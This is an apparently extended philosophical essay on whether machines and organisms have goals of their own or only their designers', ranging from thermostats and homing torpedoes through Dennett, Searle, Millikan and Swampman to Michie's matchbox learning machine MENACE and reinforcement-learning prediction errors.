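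The marble and the pendulum also differ from the heater in their source of energy, which Bedau doesn't discuss. Whoever pushes the marble up the side of the bowl gives it the energy that brings it back. The same is true of the pendulum with the magnet, since pulling the bob aside takes work against both gravity and the magnet. When cold weather cools a room, the heater warms it with energy from a separate supply, and the fall in temperature only affects how much heat it releases.

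But this doesn't solve the whole problem, because the sun works in much the same way, and hardly anyone would say that it is trying to shine steadily. If the nuclear reactions in its core slowed down, the core would shrink under its own weight and get hotter, and the reactions would speed up again. The energy comes from a large store of hydrogen, and a small change in temperature has a big effect on how fast the sun releases it.

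### Reference values

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought that persistence was only half of having a goal. In *Intentions*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, he discusses Builder, a simple agent that stacks blocks into a tower and rebuilds the tower when someone knocks it down. Builder only keeps finding blocks and putting them on top of other blocks, though it looks as if it wants a tower. Minsky would agree that it wants one only if it contained something like an image or description of a tower, and a mechanism that keeps working until the blocks match the description.

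In Powers's theory, the reference value has a similar role, and it needn't look like the state it stands for. A cruise control's setting for 65 miles per hour is only an electrical signal, but the system compares the car's speed with it and acts on the difference.

This reply deals with several of the earlier cases. A clock contains no reference value for being run down, so running down is not its goal. The cat at the empty mousehole can be after a mouse because something in its brain specifies what it is waiting for, whether or not there is a mouse. Even the person looking for the impossible fraction can compare each candidate with a description of it. But outward behaviour alone no longer determines what a thing's goal is. The goal also depends on what is inside the object, which Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately left out of their account.

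Looking inside a mechanism can also change which goal we attribute to it. The heater's reference value is 20 degrees, but an observer who watched only the room would probably say its goal was about 18. 20 seems the better answer, because the heater runs only while the room is below 20, and a stronger response would bring the room closer to 20 and further from 18.

The reference value can be hard to locate. Watt's governor has no separate signal for the right speed, which depends on the weight of the balls and the shape of the linkage. In Walter's tortoise, the nearest thing is the level of light at which the steering starts again. These are descriptions only in a loose sense. A more practical test is whether someone can alter one part so that the system holds a different state by the same kind of correction. If the householder turns the heater's dial from 20 to 23, the room settles at 20.7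 when it is 0 outside, and the heater resists cold weather as well as it did before. Similarly, heavier balls or a different spring would make a governor hold an engine at another speed. The sun has no such part, and making it shine at a different steady rate would mean changing its mass or composition.

Minsky thought it was futile to ask whether machines with such descriptions really want anything. He pointed out that one can also predict a rolling ball perfectly by treating it as a machine whose goal is to reduce its own energy, as the eighteenth-century physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert had shown. But even though the prediction works, the ball contains no reference value that someone could reset to make it roll to the top of the hill, the way turning a dial changes what the heater does.

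## Whether a machine's goal belongs to its designer

A thermostat's dial sets the temperature that the heater steers towards, but somebody turned the dial, and somebody else decided that the heater should have one. A defender of the purpose version can accept that feedback explains how the heater steers and still say that the end belongs to those people. But a machine's goal can come from someone without remaining that person's goal instead of the machine's, just as people's accents are their own even though they got them from those who brought them up.

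### The archer's arrow

In his fifth way, Aquinas argues that natural bodies without knowledge act for an end, since they always or nearly always behave in the same way and get the best result. He thinks this can't be chance, and that a thing without knowledge can't tend towards an end unless someone with knowledge directs it, as an archer directs an arrow. He concludes that an intelligent being directs all natural things to their ends.

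The arrow suits Aquinas's argument because it doesn't respond to the target. If the target moves while the arrow is in the air, the arrow lands where the target used to be, so the archer did all the aiming. A homing torpedo would follow the target. Aquinas could correctly reply that an intelligent engineer gave the torpedo this ability. But then his principle requires only that some intelligence was involved at some stage, which leaves open whose goal the torpedo is pursuing now.

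Aquinas thought that a creature could owe its whole way of behaving to a designer and still have desires. In his *Disputed Questions on Truth*, he says that an archer merely pushes the arrow, while a natural thing receives from its maker a form that inclines it towards its end, as heaviness inclines a stone to fall. The inclination belongs to the stone, though it comes from God. In the *Summa Theologiae*, he discusses a hound that chases a stag to a place where three paths meet, sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and takes the third without sniffing. Aquinas denies that the hound has reasoned or chosen. He thinks that God ordered its behaviour, as a craftsman orders the movements of a clock, but he does not doubt that hounds have appetites.

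He thought much the same about people, whom God made and whose wills God inclines towards the good. Anyone who shares this theology believes that God designed human beings and that their desires are still their own, so they can't also hold that nothing designed has desires.

### Kant's watch

Immanuel Kant distinguished machines from living things by how they get their form. In section 65 of the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), he observed that one wheel of a watch moves another but doesn't produce it. A watch doesn't make other watches, replace its missing parts or repair itself. Its form comes from someone outside it, who had an idea of the whole watch before making it. A tree grows its own leaves, and the leaves feed the tree. Kant concluded that a machine has only moving power, while an organism also has a power to form itself.

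This explains why people look outside a watch for its maker, but it may not settle which things have goals. A mule can't reproduce and an old dog can't regrow a tooth, but both want to eat. A heater that replaced its failed sensors with spares would repair itself to a small extent, but hardly anyone would think it had begun to want the room warm.

Kant's distinction between machines and organisms may also become harder to maintain. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker expected the distinction between artefacts and natural objects to become increasingly fuzzy. In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) quotes her list of cases that are hard to classify, including computer programs that mutate, reproduce and compete with one another, and rats with electrodes that steer their movements.

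Kant also didn't claim to know that organisms have purposes. He thought we have to study them as if they did, because we can't make sense of them by mechanical causes alone, but he treated this as a rule for our enquiries rather than a known fact about organisms. So he doesn't give defenders of the purpose version the proof they would like that a tree has purposes of its own while a watch's purposes come only from its designer.

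### Jonas and the torpedo's pilot

Hans Jonas was thinking of machines that steer when he criticised cybernetics in 1953. His argument about the homing torpedo goes roughly like this:

1. No single part of the torpedo has the purpose of hitting the ship. The detector only detects, and the rudder only turns.
2. If a pilot sits inside and steers, there is a purpose aboard, and it is his.
3. If a device replaces the pilot and does his steering for him, it is one more part, and no new owner of the purpose appears.
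4. So the torpedo serves a purpose, which belongs to the people who launch it, but has none.

The first step doesn't support the conclusion by itself. No nerve cell in the pilot's brain has the purpose of hitting the ship either. Each cell fires or doesn't, depending on the signals it gets from other cells. If a whole could have only the purposes that one of its parts has, the pilot would have none. Jonas could answer that we know from our own experience that people have purposes, so we needn't find them in the cells. That is a good answer for the pilot, but it means we can't rule out a purpose in the torpedo by examining its parts, so the argument has to depend on the third step.

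Whether the purpose gets a new owner depends on what replaces the pilot. A second man would be a new owner, because the purpose would now be his, but most people will agree with Jonas that a microphone and a few relays would not be. Since the second man and the relays both take over the pilot's job, the difference must be that both men have something the relays lack.

Jonas is right that steering alone doesn't give a machine a goal of its own. One pilot may steer a torpedo at a ship because he wants to sink it, and another because he fears a court martial. A device that copies their steering doesn't copy their reasons. Jonas thought the torpedo's relays lack a living body's need to keep itself going. But if that need is what matters, a defender of his view can argue from it directly, and the example of removing the pilot from the torpedo adds nothing to the argument.

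He also considered a soldier under orders, who can carry out a purpose that isn't his. A courier with a sealed message may not know what the general hopes to achieve by it. The courier then serves the general's purpose without having it, and it would be hard to describe armies without this distinction.

But while the courier serves the general's purpose, he has purposes of his own, such as getting through the lines, delivering the message and staying alive. So the fact that the torpedo serves the navy doesn't show that it has no purposes of its own. The courier also got one of his purposes from the general, since nobody would have wanted to take that message to that village without the general's order. Once he has set out, though, the courier is the one trying to get there, and he may keep trying after the general is dead.

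Torpedoes can also work against the purposes of the people who launch them. In 1943 the German navy introduced one that homed on the noise of propellers. U-boat crews had orders to dive or run silently after firing it, in case it turned round and homed on their own boat. A torpedo that did so would have been steering by noise as well as ever, but not serving the crew's purpose. Jonas could accept this and reply that steering towards something is not the same as having a purpose.

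### Searle's thirsty lawn

The American philosopher John Searle distinguished three kinds of statement about thirst. A man who says that he is thirsty reports a state he is really in. If he says that his lawn is thirsty, he means that it needs watering, and the lawn has no mental state. Searle called such talk "as-if". If the man says that the French sentence "J'ai soif" means "I am thirsty", he is right, but the sentence has this meaning only because French speakers use it that way. Searle called this kind of meaning "derived".

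Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the way thoughts, desires and sentences are about something, as a desire for water is about water. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *speech acts and intentionality*, Searle thought that language derives its intentionality from the intrinsic intentionality of the mind or brain, which is biologically more basic.

Like the French sentence, the number 20 on a heater's dial gets its meaning from people, who use it to stand for a temperature. Saying that the heater wants the room to be at 20 degrees is more like saying that the lawn is thirsty. If that is right, it counts against both the idea that the heater has desires and the conclusion of the old argument. The engineer would have desires but the heater would have none, not even one that really belonged to her. Someone could talk about what the heater "wants" without referring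 to her, just as one can call a lawn thirsty without thinking of the gardener.

A heater's reference value is harder to dismiss than a lawn's thirst, because it helps to cause the heater's behaviour. Searle (1997), in *The Explanation of Cognition*, distinguishes following a rule from merely behaving as a rule describes. A falling stone covers a distance of ½gt² in time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, but the stone isn't following the formula. When Searle drives in England, he follows the rule "drive on the left", and the content of that rule is part of what causes his driving. The rule "keep the steering wheel nearest the centre line" would produce the same driving in a British car, but it isn't the one he follows.

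The heater resembles the driver in that turning its dial changes its behaviour, whereas no formula about a stone changes the stone's behaviour. But it resembles the stone in several other respects. Searle adds that a rule determines what counts as success or failure for the agent, that the agent can break it, and that the agent could at least in principle become conscious of it. He had already argued in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990) that all unconscious intentionality must be accessible to consciousness in principle, a test the heater fails.

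Searle's reason for denying that a heater has goals does not depend on who, if anyone, designed it. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he allowed that a man-made machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he thought that running a program was not enough to give it those powers. His main objection to thinking computers would also apply to a computer that had assembled itself by accident, so it does not support the view, sometimes attributed to him, that a machine can have only its maker's purposes.

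### Baker's argument and the notched disks

Berkich discusses a parallel claim about action, that any agency a machine has derives from its designer's, even if the machine sometimes surprises the designer. He takes his main argument for it from a 1981 article by Baker. She argued that an agent must be able to form intentions, that forming intentions requires a first-person perspective, and that machines don't have one.

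Baker thought that to intend something is to endorse a thought of the form "I shall do A". No description can replace the "I" in that thought. Oedipus demanded that someone find the killer of Laius without knowing that he was the killer, so he was thinking about himself, but not as "I". Baker held that no amount of third-person information about a person forces anyone to the thought "that is me". She thought computers have only such information and rules for transforming it, and so can never form an intention.

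Berkich replies that her condition is too strict even for people. A caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger climbs the nearest tree. If he first had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger", he would lose time he needs to escape. Berkich prefers the philosopher Donald Davidson's account, on which someone acts with an intention if a belief and a favourable attitude cause the action in the right way.

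Davidson had to add "in the right way" because of cases like this one. Smith boards a plane marked "London" to fly to England. The plane is going to London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England without Smith noticing. Smith's belief and his wish caused him to board, and he gets where he wanted to go, but only by luck. Davidson's account doesn't require Smith to think of himself as "I". Berkich argues that the belief it does require can be about the agent even if the agent isn't self-conscious.

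Baker later moved in this direction herself. She accepted that a dog has a simple point of view and a minimal kind of agency. It wants its bone, so it digs where the bone is, without any concept of itself. She also argued that being made for a purpose doesn't make a thing deficient.

Berkich's other reply is about programming. He describes a wind-up toy car that came with a set of plastic disks. Each disk had notches round its edge, and when a notch reached a lever, the wheels turned. One disk sent the car along one route and another disk along another, so whoever cut the notches had settled the route. Berkich thinks that Baker treated every machine as a more complicated version of this car. He imagines four ways of changing it:

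- An echo-locator on the front lets the disk notch itself in response to obstacles.
- The car has a place to get to, and it adjusts the notches according to whether it is getting closer.
- The car starts with many disks, discards those that leave it stuck, and uses the others as patterns for new ones.
- One disk makes further disks, which may contain information about obstacles and paths.

Real machines do things of each kind, and the programmer may be unable to say in advance what the machine will do. Berkich also cites Spirit and Opportunity, two rovers that NASA sent to Mars. People at mission control told them where to go, and the rovers mapped the ground, compared the slopes and obstacles on possible routes, and chose a route. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and grants that he would need a further argument to show that a computer can have beliefs and attitudes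 at all.

He has a good case that the designer doesn't supply everything a machine uses to decide what to do, but a weaker one that the designer doesn't supply the machine's goal. Someone chose the place the second car is trying to reach, and someone decided that the third car should throw away disks that get it stuck. Mission control chose the rovers' destinations. Most of what these machines work out for themselves is how to achieve those goals.

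*Human Goals Are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) makes a similar point about AI systems. It accepts that they can identify and pursue goals, but argues that they can't be morally responsible because they depend on human goals and values that people built into their design. Responsibility may well require more than pursuing a goal, but dependence on values that came from elsewhere can't be enough to rule it out. Children also get most of their first values from other people, and we eventually hold them responsible.

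### A coin detector in Panama

Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, accepted that machines have only derived goals and meanings, and argued that people are no different. He began with the part of an American drinks machine that checks whether a coin is a quarter. When a quarter goes in, the device enters a state he called Q and accepts the coin. Sometimes it also enters Q when someone puts in a metal slug, and we call that a mistake.

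A coin detector responds to weight, thickness, diameter and material, so it accepts a slug that matches a quarter closely enough in these properties. Nothing in the device makes this a mistake, and one could equally well describe it as a detector of quarters or slugs that is working perfectly. It counts as a quarter detector because its makers, owners and users want quarters.

Dennett then imagined moving the device to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984 American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines couldn't tell the two apart. Suppose the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama picks the device because it can detect quarter-balboas. In Dennett's view, state Q now means that a quarter-balboa has gone in, and a US quarter has become a kind of slug. What counts as a mistake has changed, although nobody has altered the device.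 If the device had reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa would mean nothing until somebody decided to use the device there.

Most of Dennett's opponents agreed with him about the coin detector. When he first brought up such a device, the philosopher Jerry Fodor called it irrelevant, because everyone knew that artefacts had only derived meaning. They disagreed with him about people. Suppose Jones sees a horse and thinks "horse", and is then taken to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to a different species. When he sees one of them, does he mistakenly believe that it is a horse, or correctly believe that it is one of the local animals? Fodor, Searle and others thought there must be a fact about which belief Jones has, even if nobody can find it out. Dennett thought there need be no such fact, just as there is none for the coin detector.

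The example works less well for goals than for meanings. Moving the coin detector changes what its owners use it for, but it still responds to the same weights and sizes. Similarly, a homing torpedo that a coastguard fitted with a lifeboat instead of a warhead would serve a new purpose but still steer towards propeller noise. The users' intentions determine what such a machine is for, but not what it steers towards.

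### The robot and its sleeping owner

Dennett's other example is a machine that has to look after itself. Someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century and arranges to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for more than 400 years, and the sleeper can't rely on distant descendants to provide them. The sleeper could install the capsule at a fixed site with plenty of sunlight and water, but then it couldn't move if someone decided to build a road there. So the sleeper puts it inside a large robot that can move out of danger and look for energy.

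The sleeper will be unconscious and unable to give instructions, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, in which case the robot will compete with other robots for fuel and may do better by forming alliances with them. It will need to learn from its errors and track its own internal states. It will set itself further goals in order to preserve its owner. Some may take a century, and some may be bad ideas. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission for a different one.

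If anything with a designer has only derived goals, then this robot never really plans or decides anything, however well it manages. Dennett asked his readers to apply the same standard to themselves. Richard Dawkins popularized the view that living bodies are survival machines, shaped by natural selection to carry genes into the next generation, much as the robot carries its owner. Genes don't know anything and can't look after themselves. If the robot's goals belong only to its owner because of what the robot is for, then by the same reasoning ours belong to our genes, or to natural selection.

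Dennett accepted this conclusion without alarm. He thought our goals and meanings are derived but real, and that a robot's could be real in the same way. The only original source would be natural selection, which doesn't represent anything or look ahead. It can still favour a feature for one of its effects, as it favoured hearts because they pump blood and not because they make a regular sound. Dennett's *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* quotes an 1868 critic who complained that, if Darwin was right, one could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thought this was an accurate summary and that Darwin was right.

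Even readers who don't go as far as Dennett can find his comparison persuasive. If they are sure that people's desires are their own, they can take it as a reason to reject the claim about the robot, since both cases used the same principle. It is hard to apply the principle to the robot and ignore it for people without finding a difference between them.

### Whether natural selection is a designer

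Searle thought there was an obvious difference, because natural selection is not a designer. In his view, Darwin's achievement was to remove purpose from the explanation of living things, so it makes no sense to say that evolution has purposes and passes them on to us. Some animals had more surviving offspring than others, but that process set no standard that anyone could meet or fail to meet. Searle even thought that hearts have the function of pumping blood only relative to observers who value life.

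This is a strong reply to the step from robots to people. A goal can belong to someone else only if someone else has it. The sleeper did want to reach 2401, but genes don't want anything, and Dennett himself said that selection has no foresight and represents nothing.

But Searle's reply to Dennett doesn't show that the robot lacks goals of its own. The robot had a designer and people didn't, but we still need a reason to think this difference matters. Suppose an engineer could build an exact copy of a hungry man, atom by atom. By Searle's own account of causal powers, the copy would be hungry too, even though somebody had made it on purpose. Searle can therefore still claim that human desires are original, but he can't say that a machine lacks original desires because it was designed.

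For generations, shepherds bred from the collies that were best at herding, because they wanted to move sheep. A modern collie's urge to herd therefore exists partly because those shepherds had a use for it. In a garden with no sheep and no shepherd, the dog may still round up the children. It would be odd to say that this desire belongs to long-dead breeders rather than to the dog.

### Parts, ends and standards of success

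A designer may supply a machine's parts, the goal it steers towards, and the standard by which it succeeds or fails, but these can come from different people. The engineer who designed the heater supplied its parts, but the householder set it to 20 degrees, and the engineer may not know that she did.

Supplying a machine's parts gives its designer only a weak claim to its goal. A violin maker doesn't choose the tune, and parents supply a child's body without thereby wanting whatever the child wants. Supplying the goal gives the designer a better claim, but a courier and a collie both get their goals from others and still pursue those goals themselves.

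The standard of success is where the defender of the purpose version has most to say. Suppose that the sensor in the gradual heater described earlier develops a fault and reads three degrees too low. When it is 0 degrees outside, the heater now settles where

900(20 − (T − 3)) = 100T,

which puts the room at 20.7 degrees instead of 18. The sensor reads 17.7, close to what it read before, and nothing in the heater registers that anything is wrong. The householder notices because she is too hot. As Saul Kripke pointed out in his book on Wittgenstein, one can't tell from a machine's physical behaviour alone whether it is malfunctioning, since that depends on what its designer meant it to do.

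The standard can also pass from the designer to the user. Dennett imagined someone who tries to make a pocket watch and produces something that is useless for telling the time but makes a superb paperweight. Its maker may call it a failed watch, while someone who uses it as a paperweight is satisfied with it. If the user sets the standard, the old argument is again wrong to name the designer.

Suppose the sleeper in Dennett's robot dies in 2150 and nobody else knows the robot exists. The robot keeps looking for fuel and guarding the capsule. A defender can say that its standard of success lapsed when its owner died. On this view, the robot no longer fails at anything when it runs out of fuel, although nothing in it has changed. That fits what Dennett said about the coin detector, whose mistakes also changed with the people around it. But a collie may keep herding after its shepherd has died,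 and few people would say that it can no longer succeed or fail. The defender can answer that the collie feels frustrated when a sheep gets away, or that it has a body to keep alive. These may be good reasons for treating the dog and the robot differently, but they concern what each is like now, not who designed it.

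## How goals arise by selection and learning

A heart that stops pumping has failed at something, although no engineer gave it a task. Searle thought it fails only by the standards of people who value life. Other philosophers have argued that a thing can fail by a standard that comes from its history, whether or not anyone values or intends anything. If they are right, a machine could also get a goal from its history that its designer never had.

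### What a thing is for

In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why the thing is there. A polar bear's thick coat keeps it warm and weighs it down. Bears with thick coats did well because of the warmth and despite the weight, so the coat's function is to keep the bear warm. *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* applies the same idea to hearts, which people have because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.

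Taken literally, Wright's proposal covers too much. The philosopher Christopher Boorse objected in 1976 with the example of a scientist whose rubber hose leaks chlorine, which knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it let out the gas, but letting out gas isn't its purpose.

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan's stricter definition, summarised in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), is that a thing has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things that had a certain effect, and it exists partly because they had that effect. The leak isn't a copy of earlier leaks, so it has no proper function. A thing can also get a function from whatever produced it. When a cuttlefish settles on unusual gravel, its skin may form a pattern that no cuttlefish has had before. The mechanism that makes these patterns exists because it hid earlier cuttlefish, so the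 new pattern's function is to hide this one.

Millikan's theory is meant to cover thoughts and desires as well as organs. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, mentions the common objection that people think about many things that played no part in their evolution. Wanting to see Venice, for example, did not help anyone's ancestors have more children. A follower of Millikan can reply that people inherit a mechanism for forming desires, as cuttlefish inherit one for forming camouflage patterns. But the gravel beneath a cuttlefish determines which pattern would hide it, and it is harder to say what makes a desire a desire to see Venice.

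Millikan's definition deals well with failure. A diseased heart that can't pump is still for pumping, because of what earlier hearts did. Robert Cummins had defined a part's function by what it can do within a larger system. Millikan objects that, under his definition, a can opener that can't open any can has lost its function, while clouds arguably have the function of making rain to fill the rivers. Her account also gives living things a counterpart to the designer's intentions, which Kripke thought we must know before we can call a machine faulty.

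Other critics pointed out that William Harvey discovered what hearts do two centuries before Darwin, so he can't have meant anything about natural selection when he spoke of their function. Millikan answers that she is not describing what people have in mind when they use the word "function", just as chemists who say that water is H₂O are not describing what people have in mind when they use the word "water".

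### Swampman

If functions depend on history, something physically identical to a person but with the wrong history would have no functions. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined such a case in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby, destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

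Davidson thought that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds he makes. He can't recognise Davidson's friends, for instance, because he has never met them. Millikan had described an accidental double three years earlier and concluded that it would have no beliefs, hopes or intentions because it had no evolutionary history.

Many philosophers treat Swampman as an objection to any theory of this kind. His heart pumps blood, and when his mouth is dry he goes to the kitchen and fills a glass with water. It seems absurd to deny that his heart is for pumping, and perhaps more absurd to deny that he wants water.

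In 1989 Millikan compared the double's heart to fool's gold, which looks enough like gold to deceive people who know what "gold" means. She pointed out that nothing as complicated as a human body has ever come about without a history of selection. In the real world, then, a complicated body is a reliable sign of a purpose, but the complexity isn't what gives it one, just as turning litmus paper red is a reliable sign of an acid but isn't what makes something an acid.

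A banknote may be a better comparison than gold, because a chemist can find a difference inside fool's gold, but nobody could find one inside Swampman. If a thief breaks into the mint and prints notes with the official plates and paper, they are forgeries, although no test of the notes would show it. It is plausible that functions depend on origin in this way, but less plausible that thirst does, since a doctor who found Swampman dehydrated would have good reason to give him water.

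In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan argues that human beings resemble one another because they come from a common stock by copying, so a psychologist who has tested some people can expect similar results from others. The psychologist can also expect Swampman's mouth to water at the smell of food, but only because he matches Davidson and Davidson is human. Nothing connects Swampman to human beings in general. Millikan also argues that nothing determines whether his brain is working properly. She says that if it would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking.

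She may be right that Swampman's organs can't malfunction, at least at first. But if someone puts a chair between him and the tap, he walks round it. He steers towards the water as well as Davidson would have, and his steering depends on how his parts are arranged now. So his lack of history means at most that there is no standard for how his organs should work, and anyone who denies that he wants the water has to explain why wanting needs such a standard.

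Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, takes a middle position. He still requires a structure's effects to help explain why it is there, but he accepts an explanation of why it is still there. After a few minutes, Swampman's heart still works partly because it has been pumping blood to itself. On this view, Swampman starts without functions and soon acquires them. This makes the theory easier to believe, although it is still odd that his heart has no function for the first few minutes.

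### What triggers a switch and what explains the wiring

Natural selection works over generations, but an individual can also acquire a goal by learning. The American philosopher Fred Dretske explained how in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), by distinguishing two kinds of cause. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) illustrates them with a home thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, because it explains why the heater comes on now. The structuring cause is what the person who connected the wires did, which explains why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine.

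Dretske used a computer as an example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and program explain why moving the mouse has that effect.

In an animal that learns, experience rather than an electrician explains the wiring. Suppose a young dog's food is in a cupboard with a squeaky door. Call the dog's brain state when it hears the squeak C, its running to the kitchen M, and the taste of food R.

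1. In the first week C has no particular effect. Sometimes the dog happens to run into the kitchen just after the squeak, and it gets some food.
2. Each time this happens, the connection from C to M grows stronger, because running there at that moment led to R.
3. By the end of the month C regularly causes M.

The door's squeak on Friday evening is the triggering cause of the dog's run. The structuring cause is what happened in the earlier weeks, when C occurred only if the cupboard was open. Dretske would say that C came to control the dog's legs because it "indicated" that the cupboard was open. From then on, C has the function of indicating an open cupboard. If another door starts to squeak and the dog runs to a closed cupboard, C has misrepresented the cupboard as open.

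Dretske identified a pure desire for R with the tendency for such connections to form when a movement leads to R. So the dog's desire for food helps explain how these connections formed in its brain. The dog can learn this way even if its owner never meant to teach it anything and doesn't want it in the kitchen.

Ludwig's main objection is that what C represents can't explain how C came to cause the dog's run, because on Dretske's account C represents an open cupboard only once it has come to cause the run. The explanation is that C used to occur when the cupboard was open, and one could say this without mentioning representation.

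He also points out that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. Someone who thinks you have insulted him may do nothing, insult you back, or plot your downfall, depending on what else he believes and wants. The story about the dog explains one connection between a sound and running, but it is unclear how the same process could produce a belief with so many possible effects.

Finally, Ludwig asks us to imagine someone who has existed for five minutes. We would still explain his actions by his reasons, although he has hardly any past. Swampman raises much the same difficulty.

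These are serious objections to Dretske's theory of how reasons explain actions. But they don't count against the claim that the dog's past explains its wiring, or that no one had to intend the result. The dog's liking for food came from natural selection, which favoured animals that repeat whatever gets them fed. So learning gave this dog a new way to reach an end it already had.

### A chest of drawers that plays noughts and crosses

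The novelist John C. Wright thinks that learning does not change whose purpose a machine serves. In *Parable of the Naughts and Crosses*, he imagines a chest of drawers containing a card for every move in all 255,168 possible games. The front of each drawer shows a position, and the cards inside give the legal replies. Following instructions on the lid, the player finds the drawer that matches the board and plays any card from it. The player throws away any card that loses a game.

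Suppose your grandfather played a game for years using a chest of cards and threw out every losing card. You inherit the chest without knowing the rules, follow the instructions, and never lose. If a philosopher asks why you made your last move, you can show him that the drawer contained only one card. Wright says this explains how you chose the move, but not what it was for. The aim, three in a row, isn't written anywhere on the chest. Wright concludes that the chest is a tool whose only aim is the one its maker gave it, and that adding a spring, a motor or a circuit board would not change this.

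He argues that if the aim were a physical property of the chest, the chest would serve it just as well with autumn leaves in place of the cards. This seems wrong, because an aim could depend on the cards in particular, as a thermostat's setting depends on its dial. Replacing the grandfather's brain cells with leaves would also have ended his interest in the game, but nobody would conclude that the cells had nothing to do with that interest.

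The remaining cards also record more about the aim than Wright allows. If the grandfather had played a version in which three in a row loses, the same chest with the same instructions would have ended up with different cards, and a patient stranger could work out from them which version he played. Wright can make the better argument that the grandfather still decided what counted as losing. This argument also applies to a machine that someone really built.

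### Michie's matchboxes

In 1961 Donald Michie, then a biologist at Edinburgh, described a machine called MENACE that learned noughts and crosses. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie 1963) reports that it had 287 matchboxes, one for each position that the opening player can face, counting rotations and reflections as the same. Each box held beads whose colours stood for different moves. To find the machine's move, a person shook the box for the current position and tilted it forward, so that the beads rolled into a V-shaped partition. The bead at the point of the V gave the move.

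After each game, the person adjusted the beads in every box the machine had used. A win added three beads of the colour played from that box, a draw added one, and a loss removed one.

The first box shows how this changes the odds. Because the board is symmetrical, there are only three different opening moves: a corner, the middle of a side, and the centre. The box started with four beads for each, so the chance of opening in a corner was 4 in 12, or about 33 per cent. If MENACE opened in a corner and won, the chance rose to 7 in 15, or about 47 per cent. If it opened in a corner again and lost, the chance fell to 6 in 14, or about 43 per cent. If it had lost the first game after a corner opening, the chance would have fallen to 3 in 11, or about 27 per cent.

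Later moves changed faster because Michie put fewer beads in the later boxes. A box for the machine's fourth move held one bead of each colour. With three squares left, a win raised the chance of the winning move from one in three to four in six, and a loss removed the losing move. Michie reasoned that a move near the end is more likely to be responsible for the result.

Gardner (1962), in *How to build a game-learning machine*, reports that Michie played 220 games against MENACE over two days. He beat it easily at first, but by the 20th game it had settled on opening in a corner and was drawing consistently. Michie then tried unsound moves to trap it. These worked until the machine learned to deal with them, and he gave up after losing eight games out of ten. Two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses, so MENACE's wins came partly from the risks Michie took.

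A person shook MENACE's boxes, put its noughts on the board and moved its beads, so it originated even less motion than the wind-up car. But that person did not choose its moves. When Michie played against MENACE, he was trying to win, yet the beads he shook out determined its moves, including those that blocked him. If a goal belonged to whoever started the motion, as the motion version of the old argument holds, Michie would have wanted both sides to win, because he moved the pieces for both.

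A motor would not have changed what the machine learned either. The second part of *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (Michie, 1982) describes how a program based on the same system of boxes learned to balance a pole on a motor-driven cart. The motor pushed the cart, but past successes and failures again determined which way it pushed. John C. Wright is therefore right that adding a motor to his chest wouldn't give it an aim, but for the same reason, the lack of a motor can't show that it has none.

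The purpose version does better here. Michie decided that winning should earn beads, and the games only determined which moves led to winning. But the machine's goal depends on what happens to the beads, which may not be what Michie intended. Suppose an assistant misreads his instructions, adding three beads for every loss and removing one for every win. Over a few hundred games, MENACE learns moves that tend towards defeat against many different opponents, although nobody wanted it to lose. Michie wanted a machine that plays well, and the assistant thinks he is training one.

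### Prediction errors

MENACE's original rule treats every draw alike, but a draw is good news for a player who usually loses and bad news for one who usually wins. Michie therefore changed his computer version to compare each result with the average of past results. He counted a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If V is the value of the latest result and μ is the average so far, giving recent games more weight, the program multiplies the odds of each move it made by

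M^(V − μ),

where M is a number greater than 1 that is larger for moves near the end of the game.

Suppose M is 2 and the program had a 40 per cent chance of making a certain move, which then led to a draw. If the program had been losing badly, with an average of −0.8, the chance of that move rises to about 54 per cent. If it had been doing well, with an average of 0.8, the chance falls to about 28 per cent.

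The quantity V − μ is an early form of what researchers now call a prediction error. In reinforcement learning, a system changes its behaviour according to a numerical reward that follows its actions. Many such systems also learn to predict the reward still to come. If V(s) is the reward that the system expects from a situation s onwards, and it then receives a reward r and finds itself in a new situation s′, it revises its estimate like this:

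V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward received plus the reward now expected, minus the reward previously expected. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves each time, and γ, which is between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a program playing noughts and crosses gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. In its current position, its estimate of the expected reward is 0.2. The opponent blunders, and the program reaches a position where the estimate is 0.7. If γ is 1, the prediction error is 0 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position rises from 0.2 to 0.25. This program can therefore learn during the game, whereas MENACE learned only after a game ended. A common method then makes the program's last action more likely if the error was positive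 and less likely if it was negative.

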